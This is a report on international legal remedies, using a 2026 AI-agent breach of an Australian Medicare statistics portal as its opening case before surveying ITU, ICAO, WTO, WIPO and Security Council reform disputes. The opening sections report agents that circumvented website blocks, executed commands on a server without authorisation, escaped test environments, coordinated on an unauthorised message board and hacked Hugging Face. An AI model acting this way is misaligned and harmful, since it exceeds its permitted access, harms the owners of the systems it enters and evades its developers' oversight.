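On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when websites repeatedly blocked it, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It looked for ways around the blocks and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia. (It was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia, and ABC News gave the date as 18 July.)

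Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On the portal, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access. ABC News reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

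OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

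There were other such cases. According to the Center on International Cooperation, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) also lists the takeover of a German website, which OpenAI agents seized in the spring and used as a bulletin board; the takeover became public only in September. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* reports that Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found three intrusions from test environments it had wrongly believed were sealed, and that Meta made a similar disclosure. Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion in September.

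### Could Australia sue the United States?

Australia has not brought a case against the United States over the breach, so what follows is hypothetical. But Australia has sued a permanent member of the Security Council over cross-border harm before. In 1973, at Australia's request, the Court provisionally ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France boycotted the case and kept testing, then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court closed the case in 1974 without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

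A similar case by Australia against the United States would probably fail at the jurisdiction stage, because the United States has no optional-clause declaration to match Australia's. Both belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but under its article on disputes, a case goes to the Court only if both parties agree. The United States could consent to this one case, but that is hard to imagine from a government that rejects global governance of AI.

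Even if the United States consented, Australia would first have to attribute the break-in to it. Australia's published position, recorded in a UN research institute's Cyber Policy Portal, is that a cyber activity is attributable to a state if a state organ carries it out, if the actor exercises governmental authority, or if the state directs or controls a private actor. The known facts meet none of these conditions. OpenAI is a private company, Albanese assumed that its reasons for the research were commercial, and nobody, including OpenAI, told the agent to break in. Under the Nicaragua test, even heavy government funding of OpenAI would not be enough unless the government also controlled the operation itself.

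Australia's better argument would be that the United States breached its own duty of due diligence by failing to prevent the harm. A state can break international law by omission, as Australia noted in a 2020 statement collected in *State responsibility*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. The main precedent is again the Corfu Channel case. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the British ships, although the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" against other states' rights.

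Lawyers disagree about whether this duty extends to computer networks. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that states must try to prevent or mitigate harm abroad from AI agents developed on their territory, including harm from malfunctions. Kenny (2023) argues instead that due diligence exists only within particular rules of international law, and that states at the UN have agreed to treat it in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general duty. Kenny seems to describe more accurately what governments have accepted so far, but a court could still apply the reasoning of the Corfu Channel case to a new technology.

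If the duty does apply, reasonable steps for AI agents might include laws requiring developers to seal off test environments, monitor agents that use the internet and warn foreign victims quickly. Australia would have trouble showing that the United States should have done this by June. The public learned of the German, Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents only later, and the American government may not have known of any comparable break-in. Australia had no such rules itself. After the breach, the prime minister's department (PM&C) carried out the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).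 Australia could reply that a country with several frontier developers should do more than a country with none. Its case would also be much stronger if the same thing happened again, because everyone has now been warned.

International lawyers who accept the duty in cyberspace often limit it to serious consequences. A copied file list and a test file on a statistics server are probably not serious enough. Australia could instead allege a violation of its sovereignty, but EJIL: Talk! notes that states still disagree about whether that is a separate rule. The break-in would also, again, have to be attributable to the United States.

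The technical facts would be fairly easy to prove in this case. OpenAI has admitted the access, described the method and offered supporting evidence, and Australia's signals intelligence agency has helped with a forensic investigation. Proof would be much harder for the victim if a developer denied everything. It would be harder to prove what American officials knew and could have done. The Court may draw inferences when the other state controls the evidence, as it did against Albania, but in that case it found that Albania must have seen the minelaying from its own coast. An agent's activity inside a company's servers is much less visible to a government.

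If Australia won, the Court could declare that the United States had broken the law, order it to end any continuing breach and perhaps require assurances that it would not happen again. Compensation would be small, covering costs such as the investigation and moving data to safer systems. The Court could not fine OpenAI or order it to change its training methods. If the United States ignored the judgment, Australia could ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the United States could veto the resolution, as it did in October 1986 after Nicaragua won its case.

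A criminal case in Australia would avoid the problem of American consent but would be hard to bring. The government wanted charges if possible but had not worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, notes that hacking law is written for a human who intended the break-in, and there seems to be no such person here. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in the liability of model developers. Companies may also prefer not to sue one another. The head of Hugging Face wanted a way to hold the responsible firms accountable but said his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

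### An advisory opinion on AI

Australia and other worried states could instead ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The closest precedent is the Court's opinion on climate change, which began as a campaign by law students from Pacific islands. Vanuatu took up the campaign and assembled a coalition. In March 2023 the Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the Court what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they fail. Ninety-six states and eleven international organisations spoke at the hearings.

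The judges answered unanimously in July 2025 that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state must act with due diligence, and how much it must do depends partly on its means and on the scientific evidence about the risk. The Court also found that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, although those emissions are not automatically the state's own acts.

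That reasoning could apply fairly well to AI. An opinion could settle whether due diligence covers AI systems that cause harm abroad, and whether a government can break international law by leaving its developers unregulated. It might also clarify when a state must assess risks in advance or notify other states. National courts and treaty negotiators could then cite the opinion.

The Court would have much less to work with on AI than it had on climate. Its climate opinion drew on three climate treaties, decades of environmental case law and scientific reports that governments had approved line by line. AI safety has no comparable treaty, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is barely a year old. The judges might say little, or agree with Kenny that no binding duty exists yet, which would leave the states that asked worse off. In 1996 the Court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear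 weapons when its survival is at stake, and that part of the opinion passed only on the president's casting vote after a 7–7 split.

Even a strong advisory opinion would not establish that the United States broke the law over the Medicare portal, because the Court avoids using such opinions to decide a dispute between two states when one has not consented. The opinion also would not oblige any government to act. When the Court delivered its climate opinion, the United States had already given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, and it left on schedule six months later.

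## Technology disputes that international bodies have already judged

Neither the United States nor Russia accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but both have accepted narrower dispute procedures by joining the organisations that manage radio, civil aviation and trade. A government usually has to leave the whole organisation to escape its procedure. Other states have used these procedures to win rulings against permanent members of the Security Council over jamming, aircraft, patents and tariffs, although several of the losing governments have ignored the rulings.

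### Iran's complaint about Starlink

The ITU keeps an international register of radio frequencies. A government that wants a satellite's frequencies protected from interference registers them there and becomes responsible for the satellite under the ITU's treaties. Norway is the main government responsible for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, though the United States is also involved. If governments cannot settle a complaint between themselves, it can go to the Radio Regulations Board, a group of twelve specialists elected by the ITU's members.

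Iran complained that Starlink terminals operate on its territory without permission, and the complaint first came before the Board in March 2023. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on the use of spectrum, requires a private transmitter to have a licence from the government of the country it is in. This applies to Starlink dishes because they transmit as well as receive. Under Resolution 22, which the ITU's radio conference adopted, the country where unlicensed terminals operate must try to find them and switch them off, and the government responsible for the satellites must cooperate as far as it can.

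The procedure consists mostly of letters, which the Board considers at its meetings in Geneva. In October 2023 it asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled at once, as de Selding reported in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*. The two governments claimed that Starlink could not tell which terminals were in Iran. The Board didn't believe them, but it usually responds to such answers by repeatedly requesting clarification, which takes many months, according to de Selding's *ITU board rejects US, Norwegian claims that SpaceX Starlink cannot geolocate*.

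The Board's decisions, collected in the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, show that Norway changed its argument. Norway first said that checking every terminal in the world was not practicable. The Board replied that Starlink had switched off unauthorised terminals in other countries, including more than 2,500 in a single area. By November 2025 Norway was arguing instead that no rule explicitly required this, and that it would not force its operator to act without one. Norway had a point, because the Board had conceded that the duty was "not explicitly stated" in Resolution 22 and had inferred it from the resolution's purpose. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate.

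In March 2026 the Board found Norway in breach of Article 18 and the related resolutions. It also concluded that it had no authority to grant Iran's request to suspend Starlink's frequencies for a breach of Resolution 22. Iran asked again that summer. Neither Norway nor the United States answered, and the Board repeated its requests and its conclusion about suspension, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion du Comité du Règlement* (2026). It noted that more than three years of work had produced no progress, and decided to report the difficulties to the next radio conference, in 2027.

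The two governments also have a political reason to resist. Many Iranians use Starlink to get around their government's internet shutdowns, so switching it off would help that government silence them. In January 2026 Iran's ambassador in Geneva wrote to the ITU that "terrorist groups" had used the terminals to coordinate sabotage during recent protests, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The Board applies the licensing rule regardless of why a government invokes it.

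Uganda, by contrast, got illegal Starlink terminals switched off within 24 hours, Space Intel Report noted in January 2026. This is likely because Uganda can offer SpaceX a licence and a market, while Iran, which is under American sanctions, can offer it almost nothing.

Of the cases international bodies have judged, this one most resembles a complaint about a frontier AI developer. A private company's system operates across a border, the company has the technical means to stop it, and the company's home government declines to insist that it do so. The terminals still work even though Iran had a specialised treaty, a standing body and a finding in its favour. Australia has none of these in its dispute over OpenAI's agent.

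Iran has had more success with governments than with the Board, which ruled in July 2026 that American and Israeli damage to Iran's telecommunications network was outside its mandate. In December, Iran welcomed a resolution on wartime damage that it had proposed at the ITU's main conference, in Qatar, according to *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Press TV presented the resolution as helpful in seeking compensation, which the Board has no power to award.

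### Jamming of satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground. A transmitter can jam them by drowning them out, or spoof them by imitating them so that a receiver calculates a false position. Both endanger aircraft and ships.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have complained to the Board about interference from Russia. The rules on this are clearer than in the Starlink case. The ITU's constitution forbids harmful interference with other members' radio services, and the Radio Regulations ban false or misleading signals. A government that learns that one of its stations is disturbing a safety service must investigate promptly and fix the problem.

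The facts are also easier to establish, because radio engineers can measure a signal's direction. In February 2025 Estonia's regulator, the Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, reported that a monitoring station at Narva, on the Russian border, had taken bearings on two sources and placed both in Russia's Leningrad Region. The Board accepted that year that the signals came from Russia, and found in July that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure. According to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, the Board added that a war between two countries did not excuse either from its duties to other countries.

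Russia has not complied. It met Lithuania in March 2026, but by then the interference was also affecting mobile phone networks, and Latvia had received no answer to its reports. In July the Board noted that Lithuania was still detecting jamming and spoofing and had received no reply from Russia either. The heads of the UN's telecommunication, aviation and maritime agencies had issued a joint statement in March 2025, which IALA's *ITU ICAO IMO Joint Statement* describes, but it had no visible effect on Russia. Russia still turns to the Board with its own complaints. At the same July meeting, the Board considered Russia's complaint that someone in Ukraine was jamming one of its television satellites, and urged Ukraine to follow the rules.

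Jordan and Egypt made a similar complaint about Israel and got a better result. Israel first said it could find no matching source on its territory. ITU staff brought the three governments together in July 2025, and Israel agreed to transmit only when there was an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, for at most 15 minutes at a time. By November there had been no further complaints, and the Board treated the matter as resolved. The Board had no more power over Israel than over Russia, but Israel had working relations with both neighbours and could meet their main concern without ending all jamming.

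Even a government that is neither a great power nor at war can ignore the Board. Italian FM radio stations have interfered with broadcasts in neighbouring countries for many years, in breach of a 1984 frequency plan. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress and again told it to shut down the stations it had not coordinated with its neighbours.

### What the Board can take away

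The Board has much more power when the dispute is about the register itself. An entry gives a satellite network international recognition and a claim to protection from interference, which operators need to plan a service and raise money. To keep the entry, an operator must launch by a deadline and keep the satellite in use.

The Board could do nothing about Starlink at its July 2026 meeting, but it did remove a Chinese network called BLMIT-1 from the register. China had not replied to the ITU's request for proof that the satellite was still working, or to two reminders. The Board also refused to give Australia two more years for a delayed satellite. It held that the delay was within the operator's control because the operator had knowingly chosen an unproven design.

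Liechtenstein asked the Board for more time for a satellite broadband network that the European company Open Cosmos is building, after a rocket failure in January 2026 disrupted the launch plans. The Board first requested details of the satellites' progress. It later granted an extension but cut the constellation by half, Space Intel Report wrote on 3 November 2026.

The ruling took effect without these governments having to carry it out, because the ITU's own staff change the register. Governments could agree at a radio conference to let the Board suspend entries over unlicensed terminals too, but the United States and Norway would take part in that negotiation.

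### Russia and Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. In 2015 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have created an international tribunal to try those responsible. The Netherlands and Australia then looked for a forum without a veto, and in March 2022 they brought a case at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

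They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO. The article bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members added it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

If negotiation fails, Article 84 allows a member to take a disagreement about the convention to the ICAO Council. The Council has 36 member states, and the parties to a dispute may not vote on it. Its representatives are government officials rather than independent judges, so their votes may reflect their governments' wider relations with the parties. Russia objected that the Council had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in 2023 and walked out of the proceedings in June 2024.

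On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims against Russia well founded in fact and in law. This was the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between members. Earlier cases had been settled or had lapsed. It adopted its reasoned decision on 30 June. The Netherlands and Australia had asked it to order Russia to negotiate over reparations.

Russia rejected the finding and in September 2025 appealed to the International Court of Justice, as the Chicago Convention allows. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind until the Court rules, so Russia benefits from the delay even if it loses. The last such appeals, which four Arab states brought after closing their airspace to Qatar, took two years. In its 2020 judgment on those appeals, the Court held that the Council could hear an aviation complaint even if it was part of a much larger political dispute. That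 precedent will make it harder for Russia to argue that a missile fired during a war is outside ICAO's jurisdiction.

If Russia loses and refuses to comply, the convention requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's vote. The penalty is mild for a state that already lost its Council seat in the 2022 election and failed to regain it in 2025. ICAO cannot order compensation to be paid from Russian funds or hand over a suspect. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence in 2022, and none has served any of his sentence.

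The ruling may matter more as a precedent. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought a similar case against Iran, whose forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran also lost its objection to the Council's jurisdiction and appealed to the Court in 2025.

### How the WTO judges a complaint and why appeals stopped

A WTO member that thinks another has broken a trade agreement must first ask for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The defending government can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot block it, because that would require every member to agree, including the complainant. If the parties cannot agree on panellists, the WTO's director-general appoints them.

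The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and shows the parties a draft before issuing its report. Under WTO rules, this should take six to nine months, but large cases often take two years. WTO members then adopt the report, which makes it binding, unless they all object or a party appeals.

A government that loses a World Trade Organization case gets a reasonable time to change its law or practice. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm. The winner has to retaliate on its own, so the system works badly for small countries. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 about American restrictions on online gambling and won. Arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in obligations to the United States, including the protection of American copyrights. Antigua has never used that permission,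 and the two countries have not settled.

For its first 25 years the system also had a standing Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Governments appoint them by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment, as the United States has done since 2017. It argues that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadlines, treated its own earlier rulings as binding and created obligations that governments had never accepted, especially on anti-dumping duties. Some other governments share parts of this criticism, but about 130 have backed a proposal to start filling the seats, which the United States has blocked more than 90 times.

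By 11 December 2019, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had only one member left, too few to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody can hear it, so the panel's report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and governments have done it in more than twenty cases. Ministers promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute system by 2024, but missed that date.

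In April 2020, the European Union, China and other WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Its members agree not to appeal to that body against one another, since doing so would leave the dispute unresolved. Instead, three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear the appeal and aim to rule within 90 days. Their award is binding without a vote. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, bringing the total to more than 50 WTO members, counting each EU country separately. The United States and India have not joined.

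### Chinese courts and European patents

The EU's complaint against China over patents was an early test of the substitute for the WTO's appeals body. Phones need thousands of patented inventions to follow standards such as 4G and 5G. The owners of those patents promise to license them on fair terms, but they often disagree with phone makers about the price and sue in several countries at once.

In 2020 Chinese courts began to order foreign patent owners not to pursue their cases elsewhere until the Chinese case was over. A company that disobeyed one of these orders, called anti-suit injunctions, risked a fine of a million yuan (about €130,000) a day. In February 2022 the EU filed a complaint under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, arguing that China was stopping European companies from using patents granted under European law.

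The panel accepted that the separate court orders amounted to a policy, although China had never written one down. But it rejected the EU's main claims because it read TRIPS as requiring members to protect patents only within their own territory. The EU appealed in April 2025, and on 21 July the arbitrators reversed the panel on this point. They held that a member's duty to "give effect" to the agreement includes not frustrating the patent rights that other members protect in their territories, and that China's policy broke this duty.

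China had 90 days to comply. It is hard to tell whether it has, because the policy was unwritten, so there is no law to repeal, and the five injunctions that the EU complained about all dated from 2020. The evidence would have to come from how Chinese courts handle later cases, many of which end in confidential settlements. The EU had already filed another complaint in January 2025, alleging that Chinese courts set worldwide royalty rates without the patent owner's consent.

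Still, the arrangement worked as its members intended. Without it, either side could have blocked an unfavourable report. China stayed in the procedure and received a binding ruling against its courts within three months of the appeal.

### Chips and the security exception

In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It asked for consultations and relied mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which prohibits most export bans and requires members to treat one another alike. The United States answered that the WTO is not the place to settle questions of national security. Three years later, China had still not asked for a panel to rule on the complaint.

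The United States bases its answer on Article XXI, the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, which include trade in arms and in goods that supply a military establishment, and war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States says the words "which it considers" leave the whole decision to the government concerned. Other members fear that this reading would let a government break any rule by invoking the exception.

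No panel ruled on the question until April 2019, in a case over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel rejected the view that Article XXI leaves everything to the government invoking it, a view Russia had also argued, and proceeded in steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether a war or emergency existed when the government acted.
2. The government then defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
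3. The measure needs a plausible connection with those interests. If it does, the government judges whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won on this test, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it.

A 2020 case about pirated television showed that the third step can matter. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and a pirate service called beoutQ was copying the broadcasts of the Qatari sports company beIN. The panel accepted that the rupture was an emergency and that security could explain why Saudi Arabia kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no plausible link between security and the refusal to prosecute the pirates. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and Qatar dropped the matter in 2022 after the two countries had reconciled.

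The United States lost at the first step in December 2022. WTO panels ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium because a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. They also ruled against its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The American government replied that the WTO has no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It appealed both sets of rulings to an appeals body that could not hear them, and did not change the measures in response.

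The United States would have a better case on chips than it had on steel. American officials justify the chip controls on the grounds that advanced chips are used in weapons and military AI, which fits the clause on supplying a military establishment much more closely. Panels have so far based their decisions on the emergency clause, so China would also be arguing over a largely untested clause. Even if China won, the United States has not joined the appeal arrangement and could immediately block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. China probably gains as much from having filed the complaint as it could from a panel ruling.

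South Korea used a similar complaint as leverage in negotiations with Japan. In 2019 it challenged Japan's export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, and Japan defended the controls on security grounds. The two governments settled in March 2023 as relations improved, and South Korea withdrew the case before any panel heard it.

A future treaty on frontier AI would almost certainly contain a security exception, since governments treat the most capable models as military assets. If it used the wording of Article XXI, the governments most likely to breach the treaty would claim a right to judge the breach themselves. The panels have found a defensible middle reading of that wording, but the United States has never accepted it.

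### Domain names

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) handles thousands of disputes a year over internet addresses. Typically, somebody registers an address that resembles a company's brand and uses it to sell fakes, collect passwords or demand money. Unlike at the WTO, the company can file the complaint itself.

The rules come from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California that coordinates the domain name system. It adopted its Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy in 1999. A complainant must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith.

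WIPO is the largest of several organisations that run the procedure. The complainant pays $1,500 for a single panellist to decide on up to five addresses. The holder has 20 days to respond, and many never do. There is no hearing, and the panellist normally decides within 14 days of appointment, so a case takes about two months.

The panellist can only reject the complaint, cancel the address or transfer it to the complainant. More than nine in ten decisions favour the complainant. The registrar, the company that sold the address, waits ten business days and then carries out the ruling unless the loser has gone to court. It does not need the loser's cooperation. Registrars comply because their contracts with ICANN require it, and one that refused could lose its right to sell addresses.

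| Year | Domain name cases filed with WIPO |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,857 |
| 2005 | 1,456 |
| 2010 | 2,696 |
| 2015 | 2,754 |
| 2020 | 4,204 |
| 2021 | 5,128 |
| 2022 | 5,764 |
| 2023 | 6,192 |
| 2024 | 6,168 |

By comparison, WTO members have filed a little over 600 complaints since 1995. Critics of the domain name procedure say it favours trademark owners, because they choose which organisation hears the case and each organisation therefore has a reason to please them. Trademark owners' high success rate doesn't prove this, because many cases are obvious fraud that nobody defends. The procedure leaves difficult disputes, such as those between two honest businesses with the same name, to national courts.

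### What makes a ruling hold

One explanation for these results is that losing parties comply with a ruling when the rule is narrow, the facts are measurable and the forum controls something they need.

| Dispute | Narrow rule | Measurable facts | What the forum controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Yes | Mostly | The address, through the registrar | Almost always carried out |
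| Satellite deadlines (ITU) | Yes | Yes | The entry in the register | Carried out by ITU staff |
| Jamming by Israel (ITU) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Resolved by agreement |
| Jamming by Russia (ITU) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Ignored |
| Starlink in Iran (ITU) | Partly | Yes | Nothing it may use | Ignored |
| Flight MH17 (ICAO) | Yes | Yes, after long investigation | A vote in ICAO | Rejected and under appeal |
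| Anti-suit injunctions (WTO) | No | Partly | Permission to retaliate | Binding award, compliance hard to observe |
| US steel tariffs (WTO) | No | Yes | Nothing while an appeal is pending | Rejected |

The third condition matters most. The Board had a clear rule and good measurements against Russia, but Russia kept jamming. Using the same procedure, the Board could remove a Chinese network from the register without China's help. Narrow rules and measurable facts mainly help a forum reach a ruling that others find credible, and do much less to make a powerful loser obey it.

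Israel's case doesn't fit the claim that a forum needs leverage over the loser, since Israel changed its behaviour although the Board could take nothing from it. An easy concession and a wish to stay on good terms with its neighbours seem to have been enough. Uganda had its own leverage over Starlink and succeeded without a forum. It would be more accurate to say that someone, though not necessarily the forum, must control something the loser wants.

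The comparison has a serious weakness because the losing parties differ as much as the forums do. Most people who lose a domain name are small-time fraudsters with a cheap address at stake, while Russia believes it is protecting itself from drones. A body with the registrars' powers might do no better against Russia on a matter of war. Eight kinds of dispute, chosen because they are well documented, cannot separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the losing party.

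The register cases are the best evidence that leverage works on states too, because China and Australia both lost and the rulings took effect. But the stakes were modest, and both governments had agreed to the deadlines long before they knew which satellites would miss them. The United States also accepted the WTO's appeals process in 1995 before it knew which cases it would lose, then disabled the process after losing too many cases it cared about.

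## Proposals to amend the Charter and enlarge the Security Council

The Security Council can bind every UN member, which none of the specialised technology bodies can do, but any permanent member can veto a binding decision against itself. Most governments say they want to reform the Council, but they disagree about who should join it and who should hold a veto. Changing either requires amending the UN Charter.

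### How states can amend the Charter

Amending the Charter under Article 108 takes two stages. First, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt the amendment, which today means 129 of 193. Abstentions and absences don't lower that number, so 65 states can defeat a proposal by not voting for it. Then two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify the amendment under their own constitutions. It then binds every member, even those that voted against it.

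A permanent member has no veto in the Assembly, but it can stop an amendment by not ratifying it. The Charter sets no deadline for ratification, so a government can delay indefinitely without formally refusing.

Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. Each state has one vote at the conference, which recommends changes by a two-thirds majority. These changes need the same ratifications as an amendment under Article 108, so any permanent member can keep them from taking effect.

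### The enlargement of 1965

States have enlarged the Council only once. It began with eleven seats, six of them elected, when the UN had 51 member states. By late 1963 decolonisation had raised UN membership to 113, and the new African and Asian members had very few seats to compete for.

On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to adopt an amendment that added four elected seats and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Of the permanent members, only the Taiwan-based government that then held China's seat voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment. The United States was the last to do so, on 31 August 1965, and the amendment took effect that day.

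Supporters of reform often cite this case because the Assembly voted before the permanent members had agreed. Both sides in the Cold War were competing for the support of the new states, and blocking their seats would have alienated them. But the amendment did not change who held a veto. Every other amendment to the Charter has also dealt only with the size of a UN body or the number of votes it needs.

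The ten elected seats still follow the regional division the General Assembly made in 1963. The Council on Foreign Relations lists three for Africa, two for Asia and the Pacific, one for Eastern Europe, two for Latin America and the Caribbean, and two for Western Europe and a few other countries, such as Australia. The Security Council had seats for about 22% of UN members in 1945 and has seats for about 8% now.

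### The main models

Governments have discussed a second enlargement since the early 1990s. Three groups put draft resolutions before the Assembly in 2005, and their positions have changed fairly little since.

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, support one another's bids for permanent seats. Louis (2026), in *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*, reports that their plan would add six permanent members and four or five elected ones. Two of the permanent seats would go to Africa, two to Asia, and one each to Latin America and Western Europe, and the Assembly would elect the countries to fill them. To win votes, the four have offered not to use a veto until a later review decides whether new members should have one.

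The African Union adopted a common position in 2005 that calls for at least two permanent seats for Africa, with all the rights of the present permanent members, and two more elected seats. African governments say they oppose the veto in principle but want it for Africa as long as any country has it. The African Union would choose the countries itself but has not said which of the candidates, including Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, it would pick.

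Uniting for Consensus, a group of twelve countries led by Italy, rejects any new permanent seats. Its 2005 draft would have added ten elected seats. The group now also wants some elected members to serve longer terms, which could be renewable.

Other plans are compromises. In 2004 a panel of former officials appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan offered two options. The second, Model B, would have added eight seats with renewable four-year terms, divided equally among four regions, and one ordinary two-year seat, but no new permanent seats. A large country could then stay on the Council for as long as other states re-elected it. China now favours seats that rotate within a region.

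| Model | Total seats | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Seats for Africa | New vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Council | 15 | – | – | 3 | – |
| Group of Four | 25 or 26 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | None at first, up to 6 later |
| African Union draft, 2005 | 26 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Uniting for Consensus draft, 2005 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Model B, 2004 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The African Union's draft would have created six new vetoes because it gave the same rights to new permanent members from every region. If only the two new African members received a veto, the number of vetoes would rise from five to seven.

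### Who wants what, and why

Many members of Uniting for Consensus have a neighbour or rival that wants a permanent seat. Pakistan opposes a seat for India, South Korea has historical grievances against Japan, Italy would rank below Germany, and Argentina and Mexico would rank below Brazil. The group's stated reasons are still worth considering. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026) summarises a statement in which the group argued that more elected seats would preserve the equality of states and be the fairest way to correct Africa's underrepresentation. Elected members have to win support from other governments, whereas a permanent member keeps its seat whatever it does.

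India replies that adding only elected seats would leave the real inequality in place. The New Indian Express' *India warns UNSC reform would border on 'failure'* (2026) reports that its ambassador, P. Harish, said such a reform would amount to a "failure". India has also hardened its position on the veto. Prokerala's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Harish said every permanent member of a reformed Council must have a veto for as long as the veto exists, and dismissed longer terms and permanent seats without a veto as "second class". This position is somewhat at odds with the Group of Four's offer to wait.

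The Group of Four and the African Union need each other's support. The African Group has 54 members, so a proposal that all of them refuse to support could lose only ten other votes and still pass. Something like this happened in 2005, when the Group of Four was willing to give up the veto for the time being but an African Union summit was not. None of the three drafts came to a vote. In September 2026 the four countries' foreign ministers welcomed the African Group's latest model and again backed permanent seats for Africa, according to IANS's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026). The two sides have not settled their disagreement over the veto.

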